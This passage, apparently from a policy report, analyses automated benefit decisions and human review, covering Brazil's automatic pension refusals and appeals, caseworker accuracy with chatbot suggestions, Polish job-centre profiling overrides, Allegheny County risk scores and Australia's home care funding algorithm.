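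They argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to have made the same mistake independently. That independence is doubtful, because officials in different countries read similar news, and an agency with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing. However, the method probably misses many cases, because an AI-assisted answer on a short structured form looks like any other answer. The dataset is fairly good evidence that officials in many places are receiving AI-written text, often at length, but it gives little indication of how much of any backlog that text explains.

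### How a quick refusal creates work elsewhere

A refusal takes a claim out of the queue even if the refusal is wrong. The claimant can then ask for a review, appeal, go to court, apply again or give up. Every option except giving up creates more work. Where the person who meets the claimant cannot correct the result, as in Australian home care, a review request becomes the usual way to fix an error.

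Suppose caseworkers used to refuse 100 routine claims a week, and the software refuses 200 because it doesn't phone anyone to clear up confusing answers. If 6% of refused claimants ask for a review and each review takes an hour and a half, review work rises from 9 hours a week to 18. Automation still appears worthwhile overall, since it saves 175 hours a week and adds nine. But the extra work goes to a review officer who works two days a week and has 12 hours available. The officer's workload rises from 75% to 150% of those hours, and the backlog grows by four reviews a week.

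The agency could fix this by moving some of the saved hours to reviews. It cannot move hours to an outside tribunal or court, and it has less reason to try, because their hours are not in its budget.

### Automatic refusals in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute, the INSS, began deciding some pension claims automatically in September 2017. The system is mainly rule-based. It matches the features of a claim to a stored scenario, which determines whether the system sends the claim on for a benefit decision, requests a document or refuses the claim. A separate machine-learning tool helps find groups of claims that suit automation.

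*Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal Comptroller General (CGU), followed refusals through to the Social Security Appeals Council. The table covers the benefits in the audit. The number of appeals against manual refusals and the two percentages are calculated from the audit's totals.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automatic grants | 285,989 | 455,829 |
| Automatic refusals | 204,275 | 869,558 |
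| Manual refusals | 1,929,521 | 2,076,402 |
| Appeals against automatic refusals | 10,915 | 50,464 |
| Appeals against manual refusals | 135,113 | 149,545 |
| Share of automatic refusals appealed | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Share of manual refusals appealed | 7.0% | 7.2% |

Appeals rose by about 54,000, or 37%, and automatic refusals accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase. Claimants appealed automatic refusals slightly less often than manual ones, but there were far more of them.

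Some automatic refusals probably replaced refusals that staff would have made anyway, as CGU suggests, so not all of those appeals are extra, and the totals are a better guide. The institute decided 31% more of these claims in 2022 than in 2021. At the 2021 refusal rate, that increase alone would have produced about four-fifths of the extra appeals. An agency that decides claims faster therefore sends more work to the appeals body even if its decisions get no worse. Some of that work may just be arriving sooner, but the appeals body still needs staff to handle it.

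There is also little sign that the software makes more mistakes than the staff. The federal audit court, the TCU, found wrongful refusals in 13.2% of manual cases from 2023 and 10.94% of automatic cases from January to May 2024, according to a news agency report carried by Anota Manaus. The two rates are not directly comparable, because staff get the claims with complicated documents. Staff also have productivity targets tied to pay, and 40% said they mostly worked beyond their hours to meet them. The TCU told the institute to check whether its targets still made sense, since automation was likely to leave staff with a higher share of difficult cases.

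A single bad rule can produce thousands of automatic errors. The form for maternity pay asked whether the applicant had left paid work from the start of her leave. It didn't make clear that a temporary absence counted, so a woman who planned to return might answer no. From August 2022, that answer led to immediate refusal. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and appeals rose from 259 to 5,181. Claimants appealed more than 8% of the automatic refusals on this ground, compared with under 6% of automatic refusals in general. The higher rate fits CGU's suspicion that many of the refusals on this ground were wrong.

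Another rule automatically refused disability assistance to people whose records showed an open job or who had declared paid work when registering. It produced more than 120,000 refusals in 2022. At the end of December, the government decided that declared work could not by itself justify refusal, and in January 2023 there were 28 automatic refusals on this ground. CGU points out that earlier applicants who still wanted the benefit had to file a new claim, appeal or sue.

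In October 2022, only two permanent employees worked directly on the automation, or twelve counting those in supporting roles. That year, the system made 1.3 million decisions on the benefits that CGU examined. The institute had put very little of any staff time it saved on assessment into checking the rules.

INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), an internal audit of six kinds of benefit, found similar problems. In the first half of 2025, 280,231 of 543,419 automatic decisions were refusals. The auditors examined 261 refusals of social security benefits and found that 110 resulted from answers that conflicted with the applicant's documents or official records. In one case, a representative applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old boy. When the form asked, "What is your relationship to the deceased?", the representative truthfully gave their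 own relationship instead of the boy's, and the system refused the claim.

Automatic grants can also create work later. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports a June 2026 ruling by the audit court, which found that the system left out records with unresolved problems and could award claimants less than they were due. The court gave INSS 180 days to arrange to pay the undisputed amount and tell claimants what they could still correct. Claimants would still get a fast first decision, and they would not have to discover the shortfall themselves.

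### What reaches the courts

Corrections of wrongful refusals often happen outside the appeals system. Anota Manaus reports that, in the audit court's sample of refused claims, the institute later granted 27% on review and 37% after a new claim, while courts granted 13%. These shares are so high that they probably refer only to the wrongful refusals. A refusal followed by a successful new claim also counts as two completed decisions, so wrongly refusing the first claim can make an agency look more productive.

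About 16% of new benefits in Brazil's general scheme in 2023 came from court decisions. Software does not explain most of these, since first-instance courts already received 1.41 million new social security cases in 2016, the year before automatic analysis began (TCU, 2026). *Não comprovar a incapacidade lidera negativas de benefícios do INSS* (Mendes, 2026) reports that nine in ten grants of special retirement, a pension for people exposed to harmful working conditions, depend on a court decision. The institute's system sends staff the claims that declare such work, so the courts are mostly dealing with decisions that people made on these claims.

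Court cases can also affect the agency's own queue. Audit slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, list heavy litigation after refusals as one of the factors affecting the institute's queue for assistance to older people.

A shorter queue is hard to interpret. The queue at Brazil's social security institute (INSS) fell from 3.13 million requests in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July, while refusals rose by 66.5%, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026). Andrade's *INSS nega metade dos pedidos de auxílio, licença e aposentadoria* (2026) puts the share of claims refused at 49.6%, close to the 50% refused in 2022, so the rise in refusals may largely reflect faster decisions. Neither the queue total nor the number of refusals shows how much automation contributed or how many refused claimants will return.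 To find out, the institute would have to follow a group of claims from application to final outcome, including new claims and court cases, and add up the staff hours in every office involved.

### Fees, limits, staff, software or simpler forms

Governments had explicitly responded to AI-related demand in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles such as access limits in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues compared the options using precedent but did not measure how well any of them worked. The table adapts their comparison to a benefits office.

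| Response | Speed | Effect on access | Help with longer requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast if a payment system exists | Deter poorer people most; often illegal for welfare claims | Little |
| Rate limits | Fast if the agency can verify identity | Small for people who apply once; can block valid repeat requests | None |
| More staff | Slower: hiring and training | Keeps access open | Yes |
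| AI on the agency's side | Fairly fast for single steps; slower for whole decisions, which may need new law | Depends on its errors and how easily people can correct them | Yes |
| Simpler procedures | Often years for a full redesign; much less for one question | Improves it | Yes, especially if short fields replace free text |

At the benefits office with 330 complex claims and 467.5 hours of work a week, a rate limit would have almost no effect, because a tenant normally makes one claim. A fee would have to deter 30 claimants a week just to bring utilisation back to 94%, and there is no reason to think those 30 would have the weakest claims.

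One more caseworker would stop the backlog growing but leave utilisation at 97%, where the waiting multiple is 37. A second would reduce the multiple to 11. To get utilisation back below 80%, the office would need 20 caseworkers, so it would have to restore five of the ten jobs it cut. Simplifying the form so that each claim took 10% less time would reduce the work to 421 hours, slightly less than before the surge, without adding staff or turning anyone away.

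Simplifying a form can take little work when one question causes much of the trouble, but the agency has to test the new wording. By 2025 the Brazilian maternity form asked whether the person had stopped working from the birth or adoption. In the internal audit's sample, two women still answered no and were automatically refused, although official records showed that they had been on leave.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to respond to surges in demand with fees and other obstacles, because these are often the only measures that can be introduced quickly enough. They recommend that governments prepare by identifying which services are exposed, setting up digital identity checks for those services and determining which responses the law allows. An agency that has cut its staff to match average demand will find a surge harder to handle, because it has no spare staff hours to cover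 the months that hiring or redesign would take.

Agencies are tempted to use AI for the same reason, but its effect on backlogs depends on which step they automate. Automating refusals clears the queue of claims but risks filling the queue of appeals. Brazil's social security ministry has a more promising proposal. It wants the National Social Security Institute (INSS) to pay automatically when the appeals council rules for the claimant, according to Tomazelli (2026), in *Previdência quer concessão automática de benefício após recurso favorável do INSS*. The council has by then decided that the claimant is entitled to the benefit, so the software would only have to carry out the decision.

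## Why human review often misses errors

*Human review*, in which a person checks a system's output before or after it takes effect, is the obvious safeguard against wrong automated decisions. If the benefits office with 15 caseworkers used all 25 of its spare hours a week for review, staff would have about two minutes for each of the software's 700 decisions.

### Ten errors corrected out of 35

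An error survives review if nobody opens the case, if the reviewer opens it and doesn't notice, or if the reviewer notices and the result stays the same anyway. The share of errors that review corrects is therefore the product of three rates:

*share corrected* = *coverage* × *detection* × *correction*

Coverage is the share of wrong cases that someone reviews, which equals the share of all cases reviewed if reviewers pick cases at random. Detection is the chance that a reviewer spots an error when there is one. Correction is the chance that a reviewer who has spotted an error can and does change the result.

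Suppose 5% of the software's 700 weekly decisions are wrong, which is 35 errors a week. Reviewers look at every decision, spot 30% of the errors and fix every one they spot. They correct about 10, and the other 25 reach claimants. The 5% and the 30% are assumptions, as are the rates in the table.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Errors corrected, of 35 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
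| Two minutes on every claim | 100% | 30% | 100% | About 10 |
| Four minutes on half the claims | 50% | 50% | 100% | About 9 |
| Two minutes each, and reviewers let half the spotted errors go | 100% | 30% | 50% | About 5 |
| Fifteen minutes on every claim | 100% | 80% | 100% | 28 |
| Fifteen minutes each, but no power to change anything | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0 |

Because the rates multiply, one low rate limits the effect of the others. Spending twice as long on half the claims catches more errors only if the detection rate more than doubles. Reviewing every claim for fifteen minutes would take 175 hours, all the time the software saved.

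The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers can introduce. The office also has 665 correct decisions a week, and if hurried reviewers wrongly change 2% of them, they create about 13 new errors while removing 10. Because there are so many more correct decisions than wrong ones, reviewers have to be much better at leaving correct decisions alone than at finding wrong ones.

### Time, evidence and the trouble of disagreeing

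The share of decisions that a person reviews depends on staff hours and on whether a decision can take effect without a person's approval. Where every case needs approval, that share is nominally 100%, but reviewers may approve some cases after barely reading what is on the screen.

Whether reviewers catch an error depends on how much time they have and what they can see. Someone who sees only the answers on a form can check the calculation, but can't tell that the applicant misunderstood a question, as happened with the Brazilian survivor's pension claim. To find such an error, the reviewer has to compare the form with the documents, which is hard to do in two minutes.

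Even a reviewer with the right documents may rely on the machine instead. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a benefits officer might pass a claim with undeclared income that the software had missed. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The officer might refuse a tenant whom the software had wrongly matched to someone else's earnings. Earlier research the paper reviews suggests that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

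People can also trust a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. In an office with both tendencies, some reviewers would approve the software's errors, while others would introduce new ones by overruling it when it was right.

Whether staff correct a system's errors depends on their formal power to do so and on the effort and personal risk involved in using it. Accepting a result usually takes one click, while an *override*, in which a person replaces the system's result with a different one, may require a written reason and a signature. In the benefits office, an override that takes ten minutes to justify uses up the time for nearly five other reviews. Officers are also more exposed to blame for overriding a correct result than for accepting a wrong one, which they can attribute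 to the software.

### Wrong suggestions from a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how a language-model chatbot's suggestions affected the accuracy of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and at least a dozen other schemes, but do not decide claims.

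The researchers built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions based on errors that auditors commonly find in SNAP cases. Each caseworker then answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw only the question and some facts about the client, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance to control how often each person's chatbot was right, using ten accuracy levels from 53% to 100%.

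Caseworkers without the chatbot got 49% of questions right, and those with it did 21 percentage points better on average. The gain was 27 points with the best chatbots and 8 points with the worst.

Caseworkers did worse when the suggestion was wrong. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare caseworkers who saw an incorrect suggestion with colleagues who saw a correct one or none. The control group, which saw none, got 38% of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18 points, to about 20%. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly. Accuracy on those fell by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would probably have answered correctly on their own.

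An agency that tracked only average accuracy could overlook this. On these questions, a right suggestion added about 35 points to accuracy and a wrong one took away about 18. By a rough calculation, a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would still have raised the average by about three points, even though clients whose caseworkers got wrong suggestions would have been worse off than before.

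The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. They took no longer over each question than the control group, with medians of 37 and 38 seconds, so there is no sign they spent extra time checking the advice.

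Caseworkers also under-relied on good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, and suggest showing word-for-word citations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check the answers. They had not yet shown that citations improve accuracy, and reviewers without time to read the citations would not benefit from them.

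At a catch rate of one in five, reviewers in the benefits office would correct seven of 35 errors, so the assumed 30% is not obviously too low. But the test differed from casework. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and they chose difficult questions. Caseworkers said about half of these reflected their daily work. A reviewer with a policy manual and half an hour might do much better. On the other hand, 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely, and concentrating in a busy office is unlikely to be easier.

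Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, and reports an average accuracy improvement of 40%. This is a relative gain, comparable to a rise of 21 percentage points from a base of 49%. It is a good reason to give caseworkers such a tool, but much weaker evidence that they can be relied on to catch its mistakes.

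### Overriding the system for the wrong reasons

Caseworkers can also disagree with a system often and still fail to correct its errors. One reason can be *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes, and discounting it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

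In the first two experiments, with about 1,500 people in total, there was no sign of automation bias, as participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background and found selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold when officials are less alert.

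The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human oversight stops a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

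One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" trained model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

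The warning made no visible difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

These frequent disagreements did not cancel out the discrimination. People who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model tended to favour men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. Participants' own preferences affected their choices whether or not they had a model, and the researchers concluded that people overrode the models partly to suit those preferences. In its summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025)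 concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Public officials have different duties and incentives from these private-sector workers, but an official who never finds out how a case ended has the same difficulty learning which recommendations to distrust.

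Gaudeul and colleagues describe what they saw as algorithm aversion, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, and in the Los Angeles experiment wrong advice did great harm. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A question about benefit rules has a correct answer that the caseworker may not know, so it is tempting to defer to a confident suggestion. Choosing an applicant or judging a teacher is a matter of opinion, and people readily trust their own opinions. Much casework involves both rules and judgement. For example, a caseworker may need to know the rule about who counts as disabled and also judge whether a particular person meets it.

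### Polish job centres: 0.58% of profiles changed

Experiments leave out workplace conditions such as supervision, queues and complaints that arrive months later. Poland's job centres show how these conditions can affect human review. In 2014 the government introduced a rule-based system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the rest after an interview. Roughly a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help.

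Counsellors could change the profile, but they almost never did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 letter in which the labour ministry told job-centre directors that staff had altered 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of the counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew how it worked.

Counsellors had to justify in writing each change they made to the software's decision, and a green warning on the screen reminded them that the software recorded the justification. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they overrode just under 1 in 100 decisions. It says that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

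Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. In December of that year, the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

Counsellors did not always agree with the computer. According to AlgorithmWatch, an official evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. In many areas the computer effectively decided, while elsewhere counsellors treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

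Counsellors also influenced results before there was anything to override. The form listed 22 possible reasons for difficulty finding work, but homelessness was not one of them. For a homeless person, one counsellor entered "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors also skipped some questions because they assumed the answers. None of this counted as an override, so the figure of 0.58% understates how much staff affected the outcome. This was also a poor way to correct errors, because the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and could not appeal.

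Training materials told staff that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Policymakers worried that people would game the questions to get help, and the override was partly meant to prevent this. Counsellors had less encouragement to use it when they thought the scoring itself had treated someone unfairly.

After Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set the scope of the data, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses the Polish case to argue that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. She identifies four other influences on frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports her, since a written justification and a five-minute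 interview could suppress overrides even among counsellors with no automation bias.

### Allegheny County: staff who looked past the score

Staff at Allegheny County's child abuse hotline behaved very differently. When someone reports a concern, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation, or *screen in* the case. Since August 2016, call workers have also seen the county's risk score, which runs from 1 to 20. If the model scores the risk that a child will be placed outside the home at 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

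A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros wrongly, so the model sometimes calculated scores from incorrect inputs. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the correct scores, which they recalculated, with the scores staff had seen and the actions staff had taken in 11,802 referrals. They left out cases in which the law required an investigation or one was already open.

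Staff screened in 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, overriding the label in about a third. When the fault had caused the label, they screened in 57%. They were therefore more likely to reject a wrong label, but they still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the under-scored referrals they received, compared with 15% of the others they received in that range. A displayed score was counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which could also be a bad prediction. The investigators' decisions therefore matter as separate evidence that staff had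 picked out families who needed help, although investigators may have their own biases.

Staff also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that the correctly calculated model would have marked as mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff caught so many errors. Call workers heard the allegation themselves and could open the original records, which still held the correct information when the model's inputs were wrong. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they ask whether workers who joined later would do as well. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills gives a reason to doubt that later workers would.

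| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|
| System | Rule-based scoring of 24 answers | Trained statistical model |
| Independent evidence | A short interview and the registration record | The call and the original case records |
| Time | 5.2 minutes per interview on average in December 2014 | Enough to inspect the records |
| If staff did nothing more | The computer's profile stood | The case still needed a decision |
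| Cost of an override | Written reason, logged, with a warning | Supervisor's approval, for the highest placement scores |
| Overrides | 0.58% of all profiles | 34% of "mandatory" cases |

The Polish override rate covers every profile, while the American rate covers only cases with the highest placement scores, and the county could not investigate everyone. Still, the gap between them is wide enough to need explaining, and the burden of overriding can't fully explain it because both agencies imposed one.

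The most important difference may be the software's role. In Poland, the software produced the classification, and the counsellor had to take an extra step to reject it. In Allegheny, the score was one piece of information about risk, and the call worker still had to decide whether to investigate, using facts the model didn't have. Staff who have to reach their own conclusion have a reason to open the records. This explanation fits both cases, but it remains a hypothesis because it rests on only two agencies doing different work in different countries.

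### What an override rate can and cannot show

By itself, Poland's 0.58% override rate is weak evidence that review failed, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the system is wrong. If a system makes errors in 0.5% of cases, perfect reviewers will override 0.5% of its results. In the benefits office, reviewers who catch 30% of errors will override 1.5% of decisions if the software's error rate is 5%. Perfect reviewers would override the same share if its error rate were 1.5%.

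An override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors review has corrected. The table generously assumes that every Polish override was right.

| If this share of profiles was wrong | Overrides corrected at most |
|---:|---:|
| 0.58% | 100% of errors |
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |

The argument that human review in Poland missed errors therefore rests on the other evidence: the four-minute interviews, staff's fear of their supervisors, and the many job centres that wanted the system changed. These make it very likely that staff let wrong profiles through, but they do not show how many.

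A high override rate can also mislead. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected many recommendations, but the discriminatory model still influenced whom they chose. If an agency set its staff a target for overrides, they would probably override more decisions, including correct ones.

An agency can judge its reviewers properly only if it knows what the right answers were. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the right answer can be disputed. For example, the company that built a hiring system and the employer using it may define fairness differently, and views of the correct outcome can change over time. This makes it hard to prove that the system unduly influenced a reviewer, because nobody can say with confidence what an uninfluenced reviewer would have decided. The article argues that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

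Routine benefit claims are easier to check, because a careful officer can work out the right answer to most of them. The benefits office could have a second officer reassess 20 accepted claims a week from the original documents, without seeing the software's result. At 15 minutes each, that would take five hours a week. If the assumed error and detection rates are right, the officer would find roughly 40 missed errors in a year, enough to estimate fairly well how many the two-minute reviews miss.

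## Care assessors who cannot change the result: Australia's home care funding tool

Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set the funding level for ongoing care under Support at Home, Australia's national programme for older people who live at home. An assessor can spend up to three hours with an older person and conclude that the funding result is too low, but cannot replace it. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm". It is not AI in the sense of software that writes text or keeps learning from new cases.

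### From the interview to the support plan

The assessor works for an organisation under government contract and starts by interviewing the older person about their health and circumstances. Officials told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that about 24% of assessments take place by phone (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). The assessor also uses one or more of 11 standard, clinically validated tests and questionnaires, each with its own scoring. In the tool's 2023 trial, these included a mobility index, a depression scale and tests of cognition.

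The assessor enters the answers and runs the algorithm. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than other people's with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight funding classifications for ongoing care, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person qualifies for neither. A second algorithm sets the priority of people who qualify for Support at Home.

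The tool is only partly "rules-based". The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, but the third consists of regression equations that the Rules leave out, as a departmental official explained in an internal email in October 2025. These equations give each factor a weight estimated from past data, as does the trained risk score in Allegheny County. The official argued, however, that outside experts could examine the third layer because it was not a black box.

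A second person in the assessment organisation, the *assessment delegate*, then approves the classification. The assessor also works with the older person to write a support plan, which sets out how to use the funding.

| Step | Who does it | What that person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and instruments | Assessor | Which instruments to use and how to explore an answer |
| Data entry | Assessor | The coded answers, plus notes that don't affect funding |
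| Classification | Algorithm | Only the government can change the rules |
| Approval | Delegate | Can send back wrong answers, but can't choose another level |
| Support plan | Assessor and older person | The services, within the funding level |
| Review | Department, if the person asks within 28 days | The decision, under the same Rules |

The algorithm does not use the assessor's free-text notes because its formula needs answers with fixed values. It can score "needs some help with bathing", but not a note that the daughter who does the bathing is about to move abroad. An official told the hearing that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical", and that they mattered because they helped the assessor write the support plan. They do help with the plan, but the plan only divides up an amount that the algorithm has already set. One could try using a language model to turn the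 notes into coded answers, though the small model used on Canadian child welfare notes made many errors at a comparable task.

The delegate is the legal decision-maker but cannot change the tool's result. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, answered that they checked that assessors had filled in the tool as trained. She said the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. Officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged a result. The delegate's position is similar to that of the American bank staff who explained automated loan refusals, except that the delegate also has to sign the decision.

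### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in its early trials. Development began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the hearing that this trial included the override and the free-text notes.

A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department has cited this number ever since as a reason to trust the algorithm. But the trial was meant to gather data for refining the classification system, so it could not test the finished version.

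The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department to judge whether they were fit for building a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments. It did not examine the models built from the data. The firm wrote that it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. It also relied on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision, and described as "out of scope" the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

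The reviewers also found little data for some instruments. Assessors used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales in fewer than 3% of assessments each (fewer than about 660 people), probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. Assessors also seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Taylor Fry urged the department to validate the data further before acting on the firm's opinions. The review provides no evidence for or against removing the human decision-maker.

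While preparing the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026). The group had wanted the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

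The department planned to release the new assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, they had to accept its result. Under the manual, they could not, for example, move a person from level 3 to level 4. Talking points for calls to assessment organisations described the permitted overrides as "now limited" to residential care and short-term services, which implies that assessors previously had more freedom. The department also prepared an answer for staff who might object that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

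The override function stayed in the software, but assessors had to give a reason for using it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' organisations under their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first, but an organisation that depends on a government contract still has good reason to stop its staff from using the function.

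The department argues that section 81-10 of the Rules sets precise criteria for each classification and leaves no room for a different one. In *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026), a senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules objected that the section doesn't mention overrides, and added that nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would prevent them. Both can be right, because a rule that assigns a level to everyone who meets certain criteria can exclude other levels without mentioning overrides, but a parliamentary committee could easily miss that consequence.

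### What a perfect delegate could correct

If the assessor enters the right answers but the formula produces the wrong level, delegates in the assessment organisation cannot correct the error, even when they spot it. Giving them more training or time would not change that.

Delegates can ask the department to correct an error, such as a wrong answer, within 42 days of a decision. By July 2026 they could also return a form to the assessor before approving it, according to Egan (2026) in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

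Suppose 50 of every 1,000 classifications are wrong, 20 because of a wrong answer and 30 because of the formula. Delegates look at every case. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers corrected, of 20 | Formula errors corrected, of 30 | Total, of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delegates spot 80% of errors and can return forms | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Delegates spot every error and can return forms | 20 | 0 | 20 |
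| Delegates spot 80% and successfully escalate a quarter of the formula errors they spot | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Delegates spot 80% and can override | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Perfect delegates without an override would correct half as many errors as ordinary delegates with one. But if the delegates in the last row also wrongly changed 3% of the 950 correct results, they would create about 28 new errors, more than the 24 formula errors they fixed. The case for removing the override depends on whether Australian assessors would make that many bad changes.

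Assessors still have discretion without an override, because they choose the answers. An assessor who disagrees with a result has an incentive to go back and change the answers to get a different result, as some Polish counsellors did with their profiling form. Funding would then vary between assessors again, and the department would have no record of the disagreement.

### Three possible error rates from the same reviews

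At the March hearing, the department said it had received about 800 requests for internal review since November. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. Later figures from Aged Care Guide show reviewers changing a larger share of decisions. They affirmed 92 and varied or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing.

| Calculation | Share changed |
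|---|---:|
| March: 24 of 181 finalised reviews | 13% |
| Later: 132 of all 541 outcomes | 24% |
| Later: 132 of the 224 decisions affirmed or changed | 59% |

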